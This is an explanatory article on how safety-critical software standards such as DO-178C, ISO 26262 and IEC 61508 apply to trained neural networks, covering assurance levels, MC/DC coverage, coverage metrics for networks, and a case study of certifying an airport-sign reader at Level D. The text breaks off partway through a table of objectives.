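# Certifying learned AI systems under safety-critical software standards

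## How safety-critical software standards verify a system

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Examples include the program that moves an airliner's control surfaces and the one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. Since the early 1980s, engineers and public authorities have developed standards for judging whether such software is good enough to use. The best known are DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. All of them were developed around software that people write line by line to meet requirements others have already written. A reviewer can ask why any line of code is there, or where the code for any requirement is.

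Developers now want to put learned components into these products. These are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually neural networks, such as one that finds runway signs in a camera image. They do not provide the usual evidence in the usual form, and engineers and regulators disagree about what an authority should accept instead.

### What an authority certifies

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the rules that apply to it. The authority normally certifies a whole product, such as an aircraft type or a car model, and judges its software as one aspect among many. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issue type certificates for designs. They also issue a narrower approval, the technical standard order (TSO) authorisation, for pieces of equipment such as altimeters,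 but they do not certify airborne software separately.

Other industries divide the work differently. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. In the United States, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards and can order a recall. For medical devices such as infusion pumps, the Food and Drug Administration does the review in the United States. In the European Union, the riskier devices are reviewed by a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has designated.

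The central US rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised. Under this rule, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must never result from a single fault. The rule does not cover how to write or test code. That detail is in a means of compliance, a method that the authority accepts as showing that a product meets the rule.

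DO-178C is such a method. The US standards organisation RTCA publishes it, and the European body EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The circular is not a regulation and its use is optional, but an applicant who uses it must follow every part that applies. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) has the same status. It allows an alternative only if the alternative ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. The law therefore allows an applicant to assure a learned component in a different way, but the applicant must show that this way is as good.

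### From hazards to assurance levels

Well before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a system safety assessment of the aircraft. They list each system's functions and ask what would happen to the aircraft and the people aboard if a function stopped or misbehaved. Each answer is a failure condition, which they assign to one of five severity classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets how often failure conditions in each class may occur. The class also determines the software's assurance level, which sets how rigorously its developers must work and how many DO-178C objectives they must meet. The counts in the last column come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools.

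| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Probability per flight hour, order of magnitude | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
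| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E | 0 |

The probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the operating life of every aeroplane of the type, then divide by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure of 10⁻⁹, or one occurrence in a billion flight hours, comes from. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷). A large aircraft has perhaps a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each.

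These rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, though they are often misread as failure rates for software. Hydraulic pumps wear out, and a manufacturer can run a few hundred of them and count how many fail. Software does not wear out, and a program with a mistake in it fails the same way in every copy whenever it receives the input that triggers the mistake. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) states that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not carry over to software, and that conclusions about software quality are risky unless every possible input has been tested.

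Complex systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, so the FAA lets applicants use development assurance for complex or tightly integrated systems. Development assurance is all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the work has to be. For Level A software, developers demonstrate that they did everything on the Level A list. The authority accepts this as enough for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft, without a demonstration that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

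Because the level depends on the hazard, the same software can have different levels in different aircraft. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe three uses of a hypothetical camera system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a mistake has minor consequences and Level D is enough. If it can brake the aircraft after the crew ignores a warning, and the pilot can override it, they suggest Level C. If a fully autonomous aircraft uses it to determine its position, the level rises to B or A.

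### The life cycle under DO-178C

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, rewrote it completely as revision B in 1992, and released a deliberately modest update, revision C, in December 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces this history and reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. It also highlights the difference between an objective and an activity. An objective is a result the developer must achieve, such as high-level requirements that comply with the system requirements. An activity is a suggested way to achieve it, and the developer may propose another. Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*.

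The documents start at the level of the aircraft, where system engineers allocate some of their requirements to software. Software engineers refine those into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then into an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. The programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into the executable object code that the computer runs. For the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues begin with a requirement that the system recognise a sign less than 75 metres away and respond within 500 milliseconds. They refine this into a requirement that the image-analysis component recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high and finish within 100 milliseconds. A tester can check the component against these limits on a bench, but somebody must also check that 10 pixels corresponds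 to 75 metres with this camera.

Traceability is the set of documented links from each system requirement down to design, code and tests, and back up. A reviewer follows the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for. Some requirements don't trace to a higher-level one because they come from a design decision, such as how often the software polls a sensor. The software team has to pass these "derived requirements" to the safety assessors, because a decision that looks harmless to a programmer may create a hazard elsewhere in the aircraft.

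The software level determines how many of the steps from system requirements to object code the developer must verify. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the main argument at Level D has only two claims: the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. The steps between the high-level requirements and the object code get little scrutiny, and the FAA does not count the design description and source code as part of the approved design data at that level. From Level C upward, the developer must also verify the low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code. This accounts for most of the increase from 26 objectives at Level D to 62 at Level C.

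Engineers derive both the tests and their expected results from the requirements. They test normal inputs, and they also test abnormal ones to see whether the software can handle them, which is called robustness testing. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of an output that must switch on when altitude exceeds 2,500 feet. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet would pass even if the programmer had typed 5,200 by mistake. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet would catch that error and show whether the output switches on at 2,500 feet or just above.

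Reviews and analyses check what tests cannot, such as whether two requirements contradict each other. The standard requires independence for some objectives, and for more of them at higher levels. *What is DO-178C*, by the software vendor Ansys, explains independence as verification of an item by someone who did not produce it. The applicant submits a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to the authority and must make any other supporting record available on request.

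This evidence counts only if it concerns the same version of the software as the one in the aircraft. Configuration management keeps the two matched. Developers label every version of every item, log each problem so that it isn't forgotten, control changes, and archive enough to rebuild the exact executable years later. The archive includes the compiler, because a different version may produce slightly different code. When someone changes approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which determines what the change affects and what the developer must verify again.

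DO-178C has weaknesses even for ordinary software. Holloway and Graydon looked for reasons why a given set of objectives should be sufficient, and often found none in either the standard or its companion volume of explanations. In those cases they had to assert that meeting the objectives is sufficient. They also note that the standard depends heavily on the safety assessment and the system requirements, both of which lie outside it. If the system requirements are wrong, a team can meet all 71 objectives and still deliver software that does the wrong thing. The case for DO-178C therefore rests a good deal on experience and expert agreement, and an argument for a new method cannot rely on that experience.

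### Structural coverage and MC/DC

Requirements-based tests show that the software does what the requirements call for, but they may not exercise code that has no requirement behind it. To find such code, engineers measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. Structural coverage comes in several strengths. Hayhurst and colleagues set out which one applies where under DO-178B, and DO-178C keeps the same scheme.

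- Statement coverage, for Levels A to C, means that the tests ran every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage, for Levels A and B, means that every decision in the code came out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for Level A alone, means in addition that each condition inside a decision took both values and changed the outcome of the decision independently of the others.

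A condition here is a simple yes-or-no expression, such as "the gear is up". A decision is the whole expression formed by joining conditions with operators like AND and OR.

A hypothetical cockpit warning sounds if the aircraft is low AND the landing gear is up, OR if the flaps are extended. These three conditions give eight possible situations.

| Row | Low | Gear up | Flaps extended | Warning | In the MC/DC set |
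|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | off | |
| 2 | no | no | yes | on | |
| 3 | no | yes | no | off | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | on | |
| 5 | yes | no | no | off | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | on | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | on | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | on | |

If the programmer put the whole expression in one statement, any single row gives statement coverage. Rows 1 and 7 give decision coverage, since the warning is off in one and on in the other. But the flaps are retracted in both, so those tests would pass even if the programmer had left the flaps out of the expression. Rows 1 and 8 flip every condition and the outcome, but those tests would also pass if the programmer had mistakenly joined all three conditions with OR, or all three with AND.

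MC/DC closes these gaps with pairs of tests. Between rows 3 and 7, only the altitude changes, and the warning changes with it, so altitude affects the warning by itself. Rows 5 and 7 show the same for the gear, and rows 5 and 6 for the flaps. Because rows 5 and 7 each belong to two pairs, four tests are enough. In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ, so the saving grows rapidly with *n*. Hayhurst and colleagues report a few decisions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five avionics units from two aircraft models. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

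Now suppose that the written requirement covers only low flight with the gear up and leaves out the flaps. A tester working from it would produce rows 3, 5 and 7, and all three would pass. The coverage analysis would then show that no test had demonstrated any effect from the flaps, and an engineer would have to find out why. The programmer may have known from a pilot that the flaps matter, in which case the requirement is missing. The condition may be left over from another aircraft and would set off a false alarm on every approach, in which case the code is unintended and has to be removed. The tester may have overlooked an existing requirement, or the code may be there deliberately for a configuration that this aircraft does not use. The one wrong response is to write a flaps test from the code and record whatever comes out as the expected result, because that test would pass whether or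 not the code was correct.

The analysis can also catch coding errors when every test has passed. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both, and the programmer types B in place of A. Four requirements-based tests all return the expected answer. They would give full MC/DC on the correct code but not on the faulty code, and the engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test finds the error.

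Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. If the brackets in the cockpit warning are misplaced, the code sounds the warning only when the aircraft is low AND either the gear is up OR the flaps are extended. This faulty program gives the right answer on rows 3, 5, 6 and 7, and those four tests achieve complete MC/DC on it. The mistake appears only when the flaps are extended at high altitude, as in rows 2 and 4. Four tests fix the output for four of the eight rows, so sixteen different logical functions would pass them. A tester can catch the mistake by reading "or if the flaps are extended" in the requirements and trying the flaps alone. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, but engineers have to work out what the code should do from the requirements.

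Level A also requires a check on the object code. A compiler can generate instructions that correspond to nothing in the source code, so the developer must establish separately that any such instructions are correct. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement may cover 75 per cent or less of the object code. This check and MC/DC are the two objectives that Level A adds to those of Level B. Most teams measure coverage with software tools. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe two tools that they built for an Airbus control system, with a workflow that the authorities accepted for Level A. If nobody checks a tool's output by other means, the tool must be shown to be reliable, a process called tool qualification.

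### Industrial equipment and cars

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. It sets requirements for each safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank reaches a dangerous pressure. Engineers assess the risk without the function, work out how much the function has to reduce it, and assign a safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest. For a function that works continuously, SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and each lower level allows ten times more. As in aviation, developers do not measure these rates on software. They follow Part 3 of the standard, which covers requirements, design, code and tests, and grades techniques for each level from "not recommended" to "highly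 recommended". Developers have to justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. In the 2010 edition, MC/DC is recommended at SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommended at SIL 4.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event on how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. An event is assigned ASIL D only if it gets the worst rating on all three, as a complete loss of steering at motorway speed could. The avoidance rating has no direct counterpart in the five aviation classes, and it lets a car maker lower the level by arguing that drivers could avoid the harm. As in aviation, engineers then write linked system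 and software requirements, in this case starting from safety goals, and check the code with reviews and requirements-based tests. The standard's tables of methods grow stricter as the level rises. For example, it recommends MC/DC at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at D.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula that passes input numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed curve to the sum before passing it to the next layer. The sign reader of Dmitriev and colleagues takes in 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each pixel of a 128 by 128 image, and outputs the position, size and class of every sign it detects. Developers train such a network on images in which they already know where the signs are, instead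 of writing rules for what a sign looks like. They run the network on these images and compute a single number, the loss, that grows with the errors in its output. A training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. When the results are good enough, the developers freeze the weights. After that, a deployed network usually does not learn in flight, and it computes the same function throughout its service. Programmers can write and review its code like that of ordinary software, but its behaviour depends on weights that no person chose and that trace to no particular requirement.

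## Where a trained network does not fit these standards

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards body, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021; SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022), compares the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way developers usually build learned components. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the committee's document concludes that traditional development assurance does not give enough confidence on its own. The committee was concerned that gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, that such behaviour is harder to predict and detect, and that designers and users may be unable to interpret what a network does.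 It also noted that a network's performance is usually given as a statistic, such as a detection rate, and that the conventional systems around the network have to allow for this uncertainty.

A team that trains a network still writes system requirements and still ends up with a program that it can run and test. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, marks these two ends of the life cycle as mostly unchanged and places the mismatch with the standards between them, where data and a training program replace the programmer. At that stage, developers cannot write detailed requirements, reviewers cannot link weights to requirements, testers learn almost nothing from code coverage, and nobody can find unintended behaviour by reading the design.

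### Specification

Suppose a high-level requirement is "detect the runway in the camera image". Under DO-178C, developers have to refine it into low-level requirements. They might start by describing a runway as a long strip with parallel edges and white markings. But snow can hide the markings, fog can hide the edges, and a straight road near the airport may have both. Each exception needs another requirement, and the list has no obvious end.

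Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this difficulty comes from the tasks people use networks for. If engineers could break such a task into precise smaller tasks, they could program those by hand. They turn to networks when this has failed, as it did in computer vision, where networks outperformed decades of hand-designed methods. The argument is weaker for a network that imitates an existing calculation to save memory or computing time, because the calculation gives the right answer for any input.

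Where no such calculation exists, Aravantinos and Diehl suggest replacing the low-level requirements and software architecture with whatever the training program needs to produce the network. They list the training data, the network's architecture and a "learning configuration", which includes the loss, training settings, random seeds, and software and hardware versions. The data set therefore serves as part of the requirements, because each labelled image specifies the answer the network should give for that image.

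Training data specifies a network's intended behaviour less well than written requirements do. A written requirement covers every case of a kind, while a labelled image covers one case and the network has to generalise to the rest. A reviewer who reads twenty requirements about weather may notice that none mentions snow, but will notice the same gap in half a million images only if somebody has already listed the weather conditions and counted the images for each.

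Developers of ordinary software expect it to pass every requirements-based test. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that a neural network can't be expected to do this on the tasks that require one. The requirement therefore has to allow some failures, perhaps on one runway in a hundred, and safety assessors will want to know whether those failures are scattered or all happen at the same airport.

### Traceability

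In ordinary code, a trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the number of the requirement the function implements. The comment proves little, but to write it, somebody has to think of a reason for the code.

No engineer can write a comment that traces a weight to a requirement. In a runway detector, for example, a weight near the input affects the result for nearly every image. Aravantinos and Diehl note that training changes only values in memory, not code. The same code could therefore run a network that detects runways or one that detects tumours. Cofer concludes that the traceability objectives are irrelevant for a neural network, because neither its layers, neurons and weights nor its individual lines of code represent design choices that trace to specific requirements.

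Developers can still usefully record which version of the data set produced which weights, a link that teams easily lose track of. They can also link data to requirements, though this takes more work than it seems to. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every image in the data set traces to that same requirement, so the trace doesn't show why any particular image is needed. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate document, a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image then traces to a part, and each part to the requirement.

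Engineers can use such a model to show that a data set has no roundabouts in it, but they can trace the requirement no further towards its implementation, because the model doesn't identify which of the network's weights, if any, deal with roundabouts.

### Code coverage on a network with two units

A very small network shows what happens to structural coverage. Its only input, *x*, is an aircraft's distance in metres from the runway centreline, positive to the right and negative to the left. The requirement is to warn the crew whenever the aircraft is more than 10 metres off the centreline on either side. The network has two units of a very common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is "on" when its output is above zero. After training, this hypothetical network computes

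score(*x*) = max(0, *x* − 10) + max(0, −*x* − 14)

and the warning sounds if the score is above zero. The first unit is correct, but the second has 14 where it should have 10. Training could easily produce this if the data had no examples between 10 and 14 metres to the left, because mistakes there would never have added to the loss.

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Warning | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
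| More than 14 m left | off | on | yes | yes |
| More than 10 m and up to 14 m left | off | off | **no** | **yes** |
| Within 10 m of the centreline | off | off | no | no |
| More than 10 m right | on | off | yes | yes |

The code needs three lines, one for each of the two units and one that compares the score with zero. Any input executes all three, so a single test gives full statement coverage. If the programmer wrote each ReLU as an "if", the code has three decisions, and inputs of 20, 0 and −20 make each one come out both true and false. Each decision has only one condition, so these tests also achieve full MC/DC, the coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A. They cover every on/off state the network can reach, since no position is both more than 10 metres right and more than 14 metres left. All three tests pass, but an aircraft 12 metres left of the centreline gets no warning.

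A tester could catch this mistake by trying values just beyond 10 metres on each side, but the requirement "detect the runway" has no number to test around.

Larger networks are even easier to cover. Their code is mostly a loop that applies the same few lines to every unit. On almost any image, some units are on and others are off, so one test runs both branches of the "if" inside the loop. Bezzecchi and colleagues state that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

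The loss matters because coverage analysis can expose missing requirements as well as measure effort. In the cockpit warning, it exposed the missing flaps requirement because the code included the flaps. The two-unit network has a gap in its data, which adds no code for the analysis to find. Cofer lists missing requirements and insufficient data among the problems that structural coverage cannot detect in a network.

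### Coverage measures designed for networks

Researchers responded by measuring activity inside the network instead of lines of code. The first such measure, neuron coverage, appeared in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Later measures divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count outputs beyond the range seen in training.

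Neuron coverage soon proved too easy to achieve. In the two-unit network, inputs of 20 and −20 are enough for full coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent coverage, and its own tests still found faulty behaviour after coverage was complete.

Also in 2019, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. Their "sign-sign coverage" requires a pair of inputs between which one unit and a chosen unit in the next layer both switch on or off, while the other units in the first unit's layer stay as they were. This shows that the first unit can affect the second independently. The paper's three other criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value. Sign-sign coverage is much stricter than neuron coverage, but tests can meet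 it without finding the fault in the two-unit network. If the warning counts as the next unit, the inputs 0 and 20 show the effect of unit 1, and the inputs 0 and −20 show the effect of unit 2.

A far stricter measure would require a test for every combination of units on and off. With *n* units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Sun and colleagues consider testing them all computationally intractable. Even this measure would not guarantee finding the fault in the two-unit network, because both units are off in the faulty region and in the correct region next to it.

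Sun and colleagues tested their measures with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet enough to change the network's answer. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, their test generator reached 99.7 per cent sign-sign coverage, and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial. On a network for small colour photographs, it exceeded 90 per cent coverage, and about 84 per cent of the tests were adversarial. The generator was good at finding adversarial examples, but these results are weaker evidence for the coverage measure, because the generator searched for pairs of very similar inputs and, for the photographs, started from a known method of attack.

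*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the relation is weak, at least for finding faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure that had outperformed competing measures in its inventors' experiments. NLC uses no thresholds and measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if two tests give a unit the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests at +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5.

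NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, the score is 100 if the large values come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard image collections 20 times and found that the highest and lowest scores for the same tests differed by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a standard could not set a level at which testing is complete.

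Kim and colleagues also compared test sets on 101 networks with deliberately introduced defects. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of the defects, and slightly altered images, which the inventors of NLC had assumed to be the weaker set, exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the ranking of test sets that the inventors had used to compare coverage measures.

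*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment, which tested seven coverage measures on language models. Tests that make a network fail usually contain unfamiliar inputs, so higher coverage might reflect the unfamiliarity rather than the failures. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues altered 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. Some alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged. Others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong. If coverage tracked faults, the second kind should have added much more coverage than the first.

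The error-causing inputs added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than the harmless ones. For example, on one group of models, harmless changes raised a measure of extreme outputs by 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, and error-causing changes raised it by 0.221. Most of the increase in coverage came from adding new inputs, whether or not they caused errors. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests produced slightly more adversarial examples, 3.35 or 4.56 per cent more depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

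The measures were better at detecting variety. On classification tasks, they ranked a varied set of tests above repetitive ones in 26 of 33 comparisons, so a developer could use them to notice that a thousand test images are all much alike. But the networks tested were language models, much larger than the networks that aviation applicants have proposed, and both 2026 studies rely on artificial faults. No measure yet fills the role that MC/DC has in DO-178C, where incomplete coverage gives an engineer something definite to investigate.

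### Unintended behaviour

Anyone can find the fault in the two-unit network by reading it, because the number 14 is visibly wrong. This quickly stops working as networks grow. A vision network may have millions of weights, none with a meaning that a reviewer could compare with a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides on a planned standard for learned components, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast such networks with conventional software, which people design for other people to understand and audit.

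For Cofer, the central question is how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. He describes three places to look for it: between the training examples, where the network has to generalise; close to an example, where a small disturbance in the input may cause a large change in the output; and near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work.

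One example is a Boeing network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Analysts checked it with Marabou, a program that can prove statements about small networks. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another that is flying in the same direction and is dangerously close. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Nobody had asked for that behaviour, and no line or weight in the network describes it. The analysts found it because they had thought to check that situation, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code can come across an odd branch without having suspected it.

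### Whether networks are deterministic

The neural networks that applicants want to put in aircraft are usually deterministic, although people often attribute these difficulties to non-determinism. A frozen network is a fixed formula, and on the same computer the same input normally gives the same output. The two-unit network will miss the warning at 12 metres left every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of learned systems as "neither random nor unpredictable", and SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

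Trained networks can be mistaken for random systems for several reasons. Training involves chance because it usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce different networks, but only one of them is installed in the aircraft. Many networks also output something that looks like a probability, such as 0.93 for "runway". This number expresses a degree of confidence, and the network will calculate the same number again from the same image. Chatbots often vary their answers because the program around the network picks words partly at random, but developers can switch this off. A system that keeps learning in service can also change its answers, which is one reason the first approvals exclude such systems.

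Rounding can differ slightly when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, as parallel processors sometimes do. A network may also behave differently on an aircraft's small computer than on the large machines that trained it, so developers have to check for this.

Networks are hard to certify because their behaviour on one input is weak evidence of their behaviour on another. A network may recognise a runway in one photograph and miss it in another taken a tenth of a second later. A tester who replays the second photograph will get the same miss every time, even though the miss looks random to the pilot, so only tests on new inputs add evidence.

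### What IEC 61508 says about artificial intelligence

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment, mentions artificial intelligence in Part 3, in its table of software architecture techniques. Engineers often cite the entry as a verdict on neural networks. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, and does not recommend it at SIL 2 to 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the broad reading that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1.

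As *AI at work* (2021) points out, the entry covers only AI for correcting faults, which means a program that watches a system and repairs or works around what goes wrong. Part 7 of the same standard describes such techniques as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. The entry's "not recommended" rating is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. The table has no entry for a network that carries out the safety function itself, such as one that stops a machine when it detects a person nearby. The 2010 edition therefore neither permits nor forbids such a network, and its requirements for design and code assume that people wrote both.

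The third edition of IEC 61508 will address AI directly. It sorts software into three technology classes from an ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety. Developers can build and review class I software under the existing standards. Class II software needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are yet known for class III. A draft of Part 1, published for comment by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class I. It applies the standard to class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The final draft of Part 3 reached the approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from DPS, the Albanian standards body. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its page *Standards Development*, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

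## The view that existing standards suffice for low-risk functions

Most of the evidence that a neural network cannot supply is required only at Level C and above under DO-178C. Some engineers therefore propose starting at Level D, with a function whose failure would do little harm. They would meet the 26 objectives for that level and apply for approval under the existing rules.

### The argument from Level D

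Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) make this argument objective by objective in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They limit it to frozen networks, which programmers can code, compile and load onto an aircraft's computer like any other software.

The main step is to decide where the network belongs among the documents that DO-178C requires. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as a model under DO-331, a supplement for teams that specify software with executable models instead of text. Under DO-331, system engineers can give a finished model to the software team, which writes code directly from it. The model then counts as the low-level requirements, and the written requirements on which it is based count as the high-level ones.

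Most of the difficulty disappears at Level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage begin at Level C. Reviewers still have to check the written requirements, and testers still have to run the program on normal and abnormal inputs, but they can do both regardless of how the program works internally. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance depend little on how the software was developed.

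The alternative is to wait for ED-324/ARP6983, the new standard that EUROCAE and SAE International have been preparing since 2019. Kirov's 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still described it as under development. Developers of low-risk functions may also gain less from waiting than they expect. Valot, Fabre and colleagues report in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) that the draft standard and EASA's guidance cover only functions whose failure would have major or minor effects (Levels C and D). EASA's guidance also refers developers back to DO-178C for the program that finally runs on the aircraft.

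Some practitioners argue more broadly that ordinary system engineering can handle much of what seems new about AI. According to Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe*, a panel at a 2025 aviation forum called it a myth that aircraft with AI need a whole new set of assurance methods. The panel included Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the air-taxi maker Joby, and Robert Voros, who directs product safety assurance at Merlin, a developer of autonomous flight systems. Wasson called machine learning an implementation choice, one way among others to get the behaviour engineers want. The panel also pointed out that any system can give misleading information, and that regulations require the crew to understand how a system behaves but not how it works inside.

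When an altimeter shows the wrong height or a network reads the wrong sign, a safety assessor has to ask whether the crew will notice and what happens if they don't. But Cofer, who sat on the same panel, said that AI systems are unsafe mainly because of unintended behaviours, and that developers therefore need more validation data. System engineering can limit the harm from these behaviours, but engineers still have to find them by some other means or choose a function in which they hardly matter.

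### Reading airport signs at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues tried the Level D argument on the version of their sign reader that reads signs aloud to the pilot. The work was not part of a real aircraft project, and the team chose the figures in its requirements arbitrarily.

The system shrinks each camera image and feeds it to YOLOv2, a compact and widely used network for finding objects. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red background) or as information (yellow background). Standard software then reads the text inside the box. Under the requirements, the network must find more than 95 per cent of signs in clear visibility and normal light.

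The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so it made one with the flight simulator FlightGear. A script looked up the position of each sign at four US airports and moved the simulated camera to random points along a taxiing path. It then captured the view and calculated the sign's bounding box. This produced about 30 labelled images a minute. The team generated about 1,000 images and kept 500, using 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. It also took about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube and labelled them by hand.

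Eleven of DO-178C's Level D development and verification objectives apply to this component. The study addressed eight and left the other three out of scope.

| Level D objective | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Used the written requirements together with the training images |
| Pass derived requirements to the safety assessors | Treated all requirements as derived and considered them when choosing the level, without a formal safety assessment |
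| Develop a software architecture | Left out, because a single network needs no breakdown into parts |
| Produce the object code and load it on the target computer | Left out, as no different from ordinary software |
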